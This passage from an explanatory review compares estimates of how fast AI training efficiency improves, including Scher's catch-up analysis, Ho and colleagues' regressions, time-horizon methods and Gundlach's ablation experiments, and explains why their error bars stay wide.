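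Developers rarely disclose the training compute of recent models, so the efficiency estimates use far fewer models than the capability scale does. The compute figures also mostly leave out post-training. When post-training raises a model's score, the estimates include the improvement but not all the compute that produced it, which makes efficiency gains look larger.

### The cheapest model at each capability level

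The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks.

For each of several scores on the index, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute. At a score of 40, for example, the line is based on six models from January to September 2025. Along it, compute falls about sixfold in those eight months, or 16x a year.

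Scher's median across the twelve scores with a usable line was also 16x a year. A weighted average of the slopes gave 57x, which Scher rounded to 60x. Scher chose the weights by judgement and excluded scores of 50 and above, where there were few models.

Much of the difference between 16x and 60x comes from one score, 45, where the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less estimated compute. Scher acknowledged that this difference didn't reflect a week of algorithmic progress. Leaving out the score of 45 reduces the weighted average from 57x to about 25x.

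One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so almost any later model of similar ability would look much more efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause.

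Scher also removed the record-setting models one at a time and worked out which models would then set the line. At a score of 15, the yearly gain stayed between 8x and 13x. At 45, it stayed above 3,000x, so Grok 3 alone doesn't explain that steep line. But at a score of 10, where only three models set the line, removing one could change the gain from 70x to as little as 1.2x or as much as 10,000,000x. These checks address the objection about two particular models, but they don't make the individual lines reliable.

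The result also depends on which compute estimates are included. The median was 13x with only the most trusted estimates and 70x with every available estimate. Errors don't cancel out, because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each level, and a model is more likely to be picked if a database understates its compute. A few such errors caused an early version of the analysis to give around 200x.

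A separate dispute concerns distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a stronger one. The usual compute figure covers the new model but not the one it learned from. Scher included distilled models, reasoning that developers who are catching up can use existing models to help them. Including them makes more sense for estimating how much compute it takes to reproduce an ability than for estimating how much the first model with that ability needed.

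The critic also noted that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that test questions may leak into training data. Reasoning models also complicate the estimates because they use more compute per answer. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. But it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, which offset some of the saving in training.

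Scher's overall guess was that training efficiency improves 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Scher predicted that within a year of September 2025, the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model, would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.9 × 10^23. The critic predicted a 13-fold fall, to 3 × 10^23. They disagreed about how informative the method was, but both expected efficiency to improve by far more than 3x a year.

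### Separating compute from better methods

Ho, Denain and colleagues preferred a less direct approach. They assumed that capability depends on training compute F like this:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three model families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Subtracting the effect of compute from each model's capability then gave b.

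Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is a little over half of the 0.55 by which the best score rose. The equivalent gain in compute is:

e^(0.297/0.168) = about 6x a year

This is a halving time of about 4.6 months. Using each family's slope separately gave 5x for LLaMA, 4x for LLaMA 2 and 20x for LLaMA 3.1. Together, the 95% intervals ran from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

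The estimate is so sensitive to k, the slope of capability against compute, because k enters the calculation twice. If capability rises slowly with compute, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement, and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute. LLaMA 3.1 had the lowest slope, 0.12, and therefore the fastest estimated progress. The researchers were suspicious of it but had no strong reason to exclude it.

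They also estimated k from all models with known compute, whatever their training methods, and got only 2.7x a year for the most capable models (95% interval 1.1x to 6.5x). This is probably too low, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of better methods. A regression that included both compute and release date gave 20x a year (95% interval 7x to 40x), but, as in the image study, the effects of compute and date are hard to separate. Using only models with the same training recipe avoids this problem but leaves just twelve models for estimating the slope.

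The third method Ho, Denain and colleagues used was close to Scher's. They grouped models of similar capability and fitted a line through those that used successively less compute. The median was 10x a year, and individual groups ranged from 2x to 400x. One group, with capabilities from 1.3 to 1.6, gave 300x, but moving its limits up by 0.1 reduced the figure to 10x. They considered this method unreliable and used it only as a check. Scher objected that it drew on more models than their main approach. Both criticisms are fair, since the main approach depends on a few slopes and the third method depends on many short, noisy lines.

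### Progress measured by the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

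The researchers compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A 1% increase in training compute raised the time horizon by about 0.45% (a fitted exponent of 0.454). They used this relationship to calculate how fast effective compute must have grown, then removed the growth in physical compute.

In rounded figures, doubling every seven months is growth of 3.3x a year. To produce that, effective compute would have to grow about 14x a year (3.3^(1/0.454)). If physical compute grew fourfold a year, better methods supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. The researchers estimated 3.5x, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x. Epoch AI rounds the estimate to 3x and the interval to 2x to 40x.

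This estimate includes some post-training, and completing long tasks is closer to economically useful work than predicting text is. But it depends on slopes from two model families. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. The researchers adjusted for this, which improved the fit.

Their estimate may also be lower than the others because it covers an earlier period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the exponent and the fourfold growth in compute stay the same, this doubling time implies an efficiency gain of about 18x a year. The calculation is rough because these assumptions may not hold for recent models.

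Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their data, but their test also detected one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. An acceleration is plausible, especially since METR's measure shows one too, but its size is uncertain. Larger training runs could also explain part of it.

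### A best guess of 10x a year

In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 language-model study and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave a personal best guess that training efficiency improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The guess counts all training compute, including post-training. A 10x yearly improvement corresponds to a halving time of 3.6 months.

Ho put some weight on different methods all giving gains of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies a similar gain of 2x to 5x a year. Ho also thought that none of the existing estimates fully captured post-training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. However,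 Ho lowered the estimate slightly because developers tune models to benchmarks.

The evidence reasonably supports a rate above 3x, but only weakly supports exactly 10x. The reasoning gain was a single advance on certain tests, not a yearly rate, and developers publish too little about post-training compute to show a trend. Ho presented the 10x figure as a judgement that could easily change.

Tadepalli's pooled estimate from October 2026 is much lower, at about 2.5x a year, but it mainly covers the compute needed to run a trained model. Half the weight is on the fall in the cost of answering science questions at a fixed score, after removing hardware improvements. The other half is on three older training estimates, including the eight-month and nine-month ones, so the pooled estimate is not a new measurement of training efficiency.

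The table converts these estimates to halving times, with the ends of each range in the same order in both columns.

| Estimate | Stage | Period | Method | Gain per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, median | mostly pre-training | 2023–2025 | lines through cheapest models | 16x (2x to 30,000x across scores) | 3.0 (11 to 0.8) |
| Scher, weighted average | mostly pre-training | 2023–2025 | lines through cheapest models | 60x | 2.0 |
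| Scher, overall guess | pre- and post-training | 2023–2026 | judgement | 20x (80%: 2x to 200x) | 2.8 (12 to 1.6) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main approach | mostly pre-training | to 2025 | slope from three model families | 6x (1x to 50x across families) | 4.6 (no progress to 2.1) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | mostly pre-training | to 2025 | compute and date fitted together | 20x (95%: 7x to 40x) | 2.8 (4.3 to 2.3) |
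| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | mostly pre-training | to 2025 | lines through cheapest models | 10x (2x to 400x across groups) | 3.6 (12 to 1.4) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly pre-training | 2019–2025 | growth in time horizon | 3.5x (95%: 2x to 37x) | 6.6 (12.5 to 2.3) |
| Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | pre- and post-training | recent years | judgement | 10x (80%: 2x to 50x) | 3.6 (12 to 2.1) |
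| Tadepalli | mainly running models | 2012–2025 | weighted average of earlier estimates | 2.5x (95%: 1.5x to 7.5x) | 9.0 (20 to 4.1) |

Several of the nine rows use Epoch AI's compute estimates and many of the same models, and the two guesses draw on the studies above them, so the rows are not independent.

### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Scher's estimates describe catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Forecasts of transformative AI should use the frontier rate because they concern the first model with a new ability.

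Unlike the first developer to reach a goal, developers catching up know that it is achievable, may know roughly how it was reached, and can train on the existing model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with little compute, but it doesn't by itself let anyone go beyond them with the same compute. The developer of the first transformative model would have no equally capable model to distil.

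The frontier rate is harder to measure because developers rarely train old designs at modern scale. In their main approach, Ho, Denain and colleagues use the slope k to estimate how much compute an older design would have needed. Whitfill and colleagues do something similar with time horizons. Their figures of 6x and 3.5x are therefore more relevant to Cotra's forecast than Scher's 16x to 60x, though both groups assume that the slope measured in a few model families applies to the frontier.

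Other evidence also suggests that catch-up is faster. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a total efficiency gain of only 7.5x to methods shared across developers, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. At 6x a year, a gain of 7.5x would take less than 14 months. The paper finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. The 7.5x is not the whole gain available to a leading developer, because it excludes developers' private methods, which produced differences of up to 61x in the compute needed for the same capability.

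Catch-up could also be slower than progress at the frontier, because a trend line that starts with the first successful model leaves out the large earlier savings that Hernandez and Brown suspected. And if returns to extra compute diminish sharply at the frontier, a better method could save more compute there than it does for models further behind.

Recent papers use different rates for different purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of 3x to 60x a year to consider when dangerous models could require little enough compute to train on small, unmonitored clusters. Catch-up is the right measure for that question. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6x a year but uses 3x to calculate growth in effective compute. Combined with hardware improving 1.5x a year and investment growing 2.5x, this gives total growth of about 11x a year. Using 6x would double the total.

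## Why the error bars stay wide

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly from published models, so they estimate how much of the improvement came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left after economists account for more labour and capital. Any error elsewhere in the calculation changes the remainder, so a study that underestimates the contribution of compute will overestimate that of algorithms.

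### Compute and time rise together

Training runs grew larger over the same years that algorithms improved, which Ho and colleagues list among the limitations of their language model study. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters.

Suppose the natural logarithm of the best models' loss falls by 0.15 a year, so the loss itself falls by about 14%. Training compute grows 4x a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows by an unknown factor g. The scaling exponent s is how much log loss falls when the logarithm of effective compute rises by one. Then:

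0.15 = s × (ln 4 + ln g)

Solving for the algorithmic gain:

ln g = 0.15/s − ln 4

| Scaling exponent | Yearly fall in log loss from compute | Yearly fall from algorithms | Algorithmic gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.139 | 0.011 | 1.12x | about 6 years |
| 0.08 | 0.111 | 0.039 | 1.6x | 17 months |
| 0.06 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 3.0x | 7.5 months |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 5.0x | 5 months |

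If every model lay exactly on the trend, all four rows would fit the data perfectly, and collecting more models wouldn't help. Estimating the exponent requires models that lie off the trend. If two models come from the same year and one used 100 times the compute of the other, the larger one should have a 37% lower loss with an exponent of 0.10 and a 24% lower loss with an exponent of 0.06. A study could detect that difference if the two models differed only in compute, but models from different labs usually differ in other ways too.

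Whitfill and colleagues apply the same formula to time horizons. They take the exponent from model families, so they don't have to separate compute from date, but the result is still sensitive to the exponent. Their value of 0.454 gives a gain of about 3.4x a year, whereas 0.50 would give 2.7x and 0.40 would give 4.9x.

Their exponent comes from only 30 data points. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores. The fit also improved slightly when they let the exponent fall as compute grows. A lower exponent would imply faster algorithmic progress at large scale than their main estimate does.

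### Labs choose how much compute to use

Ho and colleagues' formula treats all labs as having equally good algorithms at any given date, though they clearly don't. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds large differences in efficiency between models even after allowing for date and developer. Models at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, though this figure also reflects specialisation and chance.

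Such differences do little harm if they are unrelated to compute, since they only add scatter. Whitfill argues that they probably are related, because a lab can use small experiments to see how good its algorithms are before deciding how large a model to train.

This can bias the estimated algorithmic gain in either direction, as the illustration shows. Suppose the true exponent is 0.06, the true algorithmic gain is 3x a year, and large labs use ten times as much compute as small ones in any given year. If the large labs' algorithms are also twice as efficient, their effective compute is 20 times as large. A researcher who sees only the tenfold gap attributes the whole difference in loss to compute and estimates an exponent of 0.078, from which the formula gives an algorithmic gain of 1.7x a year. If the large labs' algorithms are half as efficient instead, the estimated exponent is 0.042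 and the estimated gain is 9x a year.

The estimate is too low if training runs with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, and too high if they tend to use less. Whitfill proves this for the amount of training data, and the same reasoning applies to the number of parameters.

A lab's scale and its efficiency could be correlated positively or negatively. The labs with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a lab with much better algorithms can release the leading model without scaling up, while its rivals have to spend more to keep pace. The "Secret Sauce" paper found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which is slight evidence for a negative correlation, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. If the correlation is negative, published rates are too fast.

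Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be, using the real publication dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. In the simulation, the true rate of progress in using data was 45% a year (a doubling time of about 18 months). The fit gave 16.5% a year (more than four years) when the correlation between a lab's data efficiency and its dataset size was 0.5, and 93% (about nine months) when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill cautioned that the exact sizes of these biases depend on how much labs differ, which the simulation had to assume.

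Whitfill also made a rough comparison with the experiments behind Chinchilla, in which DeepMind researchers kept the algorithms fixed, so selection couldn't affect the result. Those experiments imply an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly term divided by this exponent, so the larger exponent would make progress about nine times slower. A halving time of 7.5 months would become more than five and a half years, longer than any Cotra assumed.

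The factor of nine is probably far too large. Ho and colleagues usually set the irreducible loss to zero, which makes their exponents smaller. If two thirds of a model's loss is irreducible, an exponent of 0.37 on the remaining third looks like an exponent of about 0.12 on the whole loss. Setting the irreducible loss to zero also shrinks the yearly term, so the ratio between the yearly term and the exponent need not change much.

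The quick comparison ignores that Whitfill's formulas also imply a smaller yearly term when the exponent is higher. With the preprint's fitted values, if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year, an exponent of 0.37 would mean that algorithms had been getting worse. That is implausible, so the two exponents can't be measuring the same thing. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill acknowledged that it could have many causes besides selection.

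The general objection still applies without the factor of nine. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho agreed that the assumption that labs are equally good was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still gave some weight to the agreement between different methods.

However, agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months from three sources. The 8 months is Ho and colleagues' figure. The 6 months is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with no published method behind it. The 7.5 months comes from a study of the falling price of using open models, not the cost of training them.

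### Missing compute, worn-out tests and short trend lines

These studies need a date, a score and a training compute figure for each model. Dates are easy to find, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. The "Secret Sauce" paper relies on one website's estimates for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones. Its main conclusions hold without those 16, but leaving out such models removes much of the frontier.

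Random errors in recorded compute bias the estimate even when the fit uses every model. They make loss seem to respond less to compute than it does, so the fit attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms. In the illustration, if error made up a fifth of the variation in recorded compute among models from the same year, an exponent of 0.06 would come out as about 0.048, and a true gain of 3x a year would look like 5.7x.

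A one-point scoring error hardly changes an efficiency estimate in the middle of a test's range but can ruin one near the top. In the "Secret Sauce" regression, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79. At that rate, going from 50% to 51% takes about 12% more compute, while going from 98% to 99% takes nearly eight times as much compute.

Combining many benchmarks into one scale keeps models from reaching the maximum score, but the combined score is still an estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved its capabilities index to a Bayesian model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. This helps with errors in the capability estimates, but not with errors in the compute estimates.

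Both kinds of error have a larger effect when the trend line covers a short period. If the line connects two models eight months apart, a twofold error in one model's compute changes the yearly rate by a factor of 2.8. The same error would change the rate by about 8% if the models were nine years apart.

MIRI and Ho, Denain and colleagues also fit their lines only to record lows in compute, so the lines can't show efficiency getting worse. If twelve models' compute figures came in random order, about three, on average, would be record lows when they appeared, and a line through those three would show progress where there was none. This selection can't explain repeated reductions at many capability levels, but it probably makes the rates from such lines too high.

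One objection to MIRI's study is that models are trained to do well on particular benchmarks. This affects the trend only if the practice grows, because a constant bonus for every model would cancel out. If tuning added 2.5 points a year to a score near 50%, it would count as an efficiency gain of about 1.3x a year in the "Secret Sauce" regression. That is a modest part of a 10x estimate but a large part of a 2x one. The critic who raised the objection noted that studies of text prediction avoid this problem.

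### What a published interval covers

Most of the intervals come from bootstrapping, which measures how much the answer depends on which models are in the dataset. Because compute and time rose together, different resamples give different exponents, which widens the bootstrapped intervals.

Selection bias shifts the interval rather than widening it. If labs with better algorithms use less compute, that pattern appears in nearly every resample, and the whole interval moves towards faster progress. Adding more models of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

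Ho and colleagues also allowed for doubt about the formula by combining results from several. But in all of those formulas, progress depends on the date and not on the lab. If that is a mistake, the formulas can give similar results and still be wrong. Cross-validation doesn't solve this either, because it tests how well a formula predicts loss, not how well it separates efficiency gains from the effects of scale. In the illustration, exponents of 0.10 and 0.06 predict the loss of models on the trend equally well, yet they give halving times of six years and 7.5 months.

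| Estimate | What the interval allows for | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | choice of models | one formula, with equally good labs at any date |
| Ho and colleagues, preferred formula | choice of models | one formula, with equally good labs at any date |
| Ho and colleagues, combined formulas | choice of models and formula | equally good labs at any date |
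| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main approach | differences within and between three model families | other models respond to compute as those families do |
| Whitfill and colleagues | choice of models and error in the exponent | other models respond to compute as two families do |

Ranges based on judgement, such as the one around Ho's best guess, can include doubts about the assumptions, but only the doubts that the forecaster thought of and weighed sensibly.

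Intervals for halving times can be hard to read. As progress slows towards zero, the halving time grows without limit, and if efficiency is getting slightly worse, it becomes a very large negative number. When Ho and colleagues refitted their revised data without Transformers, the 90% interval ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. The data therefore couldn't show whether efficiency had improved at all. The interval doesn't mean that the true halving time is probably near zero, which would be extremely fast progress. Yearly growth rates avoid the problem because they pass smoothly through zero.

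Converting a fitted formula to a halving time adds little uncertainty. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues also calculated how long better algorithms would take to lower loss as much as doubling compute does. They got 8.6 months, almost the same as their 8.4-month estimate.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

The most useful experiment would train old and new methods at several levels of compute. Researchers would set those levels, so compute would no longer depend on the date or on the quality of a lab's algorithms. Plotting loss against compute would give a curve for each method, and the horizontal distance between the curves would be the efficiency gain. Training each method on both old and new text would also separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

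Gundlach and colleagues did a small version of this with language models, using between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP per run. Ho reported that a shortage of compute had kept the runs small. To estimate the gain for models trained with 10^23 FLOP, they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, and the gain may change with scale.

A well-funded group could afford to close that gap. If a rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, a dollar buys about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, and a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $170,000. Adding a series of smaller runs, each a tenth the size of the next, would raise the cost by 11%. Testing two methods this way would therefore cost about $400,000, or about $40 million if the largest runs used 10^25 FLOP. Tuning each method fairly at each size could make these costs several times higher.

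Almost no one can afford to test training methods at frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that each test takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Outsiders also don't know the leading labs' private methods, so only the labs could run the full comparison.

Some direct evidence already exists at a smaller scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which gives a halving time of about nine months without estimating an exponent. If progress had been nine times slower, the gain over those seven years would have been only about twofold. However, GPT-2's loss is a single, fairly easy target, and training time also falls when software keeps chips busier, which doesn't reduce the number of operations.

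When experiments are too expensive, Whitfill suggests looking for events that change how much compute a lab uses but not how good its algorithms are. A late delivery of chips might qualify, provided the lab didn't respond by improving its methods. Researchers could then measure how much compute alone changed performance.

Other proposed experiments address what causes progress rather than how fast it is. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar experiment that also varies the amount of research labour, but warn that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

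The easiest improvement would be for labs to publish the training and post-training compute of their recent models, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. This would remove much of the error in the compute data and allow progress in post-training to be measured, but it wouldn't remove selection bias, because labs would still choose how much compute to use.

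## New algorithms, larger scale or better data

At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho found this hard to believe because the two models' designs aren't different enough to explain it. Ho suggested that much of the gain came instead from much better training data and from a few algorithmic changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. If so, a short halving time doesn't mean that researchers are discovering better algorithms at that pace.

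### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for language models. They ran ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping individual components for alternatives, mostly older ones, and measuring how much more training compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

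| Newer component | Older component | Gain from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the model where each token is | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| Rescaling signals before each step in a layer | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | 1.67x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

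These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced, and measured a gain of 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplication.

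They explain the difference by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, replacing one modern component with an old one makes the modern component look more important than it was when the rest of the design was old. Any estimate that multiplies gains from separate papers is therefore likely to be too high.

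### Two lines with different slopes

A gain of 7.9x is nowhere near 22,000x, so Gundlach and colleagues looked at whether the gain grows with scale. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each design in the same way. They then fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

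L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute can remove. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the formula gives a straight line with steepness α. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformer lines are almost parallel, so the modern components save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's line is flatter, and the horizontal distance between it and the Transformer's line widens as loss falls. With both designs unchanged, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

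Given these exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C FLOP. The ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's advantage at about 77x for the compute levels of 2017. They compare this with a 60x gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but that figure is Hernandez and Brown's result for a translation system. Ho and colleagues' preprint estimated a gain of 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2x at 10^25. The two studies therefore disagree greatly about the most important change in the field, partly because Ho and colleagues assumed that Transformers lower the loss by a fixed percentage, which left little room for an advantage that grows with scale.

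The other scale-dependent change is the rebalancing of model size and training text that followed the Chinchilla experiments. Before 2022, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended larger models trained on less text. Gundlach and colleagues' equation for the gain from rebalancing, which takes the Chinchilla formula as correct, gives about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22 and 7x at 10^23. This assumes that developers followed the earlier advice closely, and many may not have. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gave a lower figure, 2x to 4x, for the largest models of its time.

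### Adding up the gains

Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain over an LSTM | Treated as growing with scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7x | yes |
| Everything else | 2.6x | no |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

"Everything else" is mostly a 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from earlier papers. The two changes whose gains grow with scale account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 0.88).

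The remaining gap between 3,360x and 22,000x is a factor of about 6.5, which could reflect better data, methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, or errors in either figure. The yearly rate also depends on the period used. A 22,000-fold gain is 2.5x a year over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues give, but 3.0x a year over the nine years that Ho and colleagues give.

The first version of the study gave totals of 6,930x by 2023 and 21,400x by 2025, and Epoch AI's figure of over 20,000x comes from it. The revised total for 2023 is about half as large, but in both versions, most of the gain comes from the same two changes.

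These totals depend heavily on the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The final experiments took only three days on eight chips, far too little compute to check the 2023 figures directly.

The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform at large scale. A single layer worked better than two at every size tested, but a developer spending 10^22 FLOP on an LSTM would presumably have looked for a better design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. However, their models read sequences of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a larger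 advantage on longer texts.

Their treatment of mixture-of-experts models probably understates how much gains depend on scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary "dense" models grows steadily with compute. Their formula predicted an advantage of over 7x at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

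Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the total for 2023 to about 11,800x, and 97% of the gain, measured on a log scale, would depend on scale. 7x is too high for a historical reconstruction, because some of the best mixture-of-experts recipes came later, but the result suggests that the Transformer wasn't a unique case.

### Progress with no new algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same kind of modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with about four times as much compute each time and no change in method. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. Its gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2x, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts saving is the same at every scale.

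Starting from an arbitrary 100x advantage over the LSTM, the same series of models would look like this:

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100x | 2x |
| 1 | 163x | 2x |
| 2 | 266x | 2x |
| 3 | 433x | 2x |

A researcher would report a halving time of about 17 months with the LSTM as the reference, but no progress with the dense Transformer as the reference. The fitted exponents imply slightly faster growth against the LSTM, about 73% a year, but the conclusion is the same. If Tian and colleagues are right, there would also be some growth against the dense Transformer, though it would still come from scaling up an existing method.

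MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the group behind the study, concludes that rising compute may be producing what looks like a stream of small inventions. It is less clear how much of the eight-month halving time comes from this effect. If a dataset contained only identical Transformers, larger runs would lie further along the same line, and a good fit would show no progress over time. But more than half of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset were other designs, mostly older ones, so some of the widening gap between designs could appear in the fit as steady progress.

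The Transformer's steeper line probably can't explain the whole trend in Ho and colleagues' data, though. Their formula that gave Transformers separate exponents but assumed no progress over time made clearly worse predictions than the formulas that assumed steady progress.

### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that researchers have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, even though the two have nearly the same design and training method. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers used a larger collection with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text, generated by other models to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

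Developers also pay heavily for data. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, at around $1 billion each. Some of the money pays doctors and other specialists to write questions with worked answers, and some pays for copies of websites and computer systems in which models can practise tasks. This spending shows that developers value better data, but not how much compute the data saves. Millidge described the argument as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

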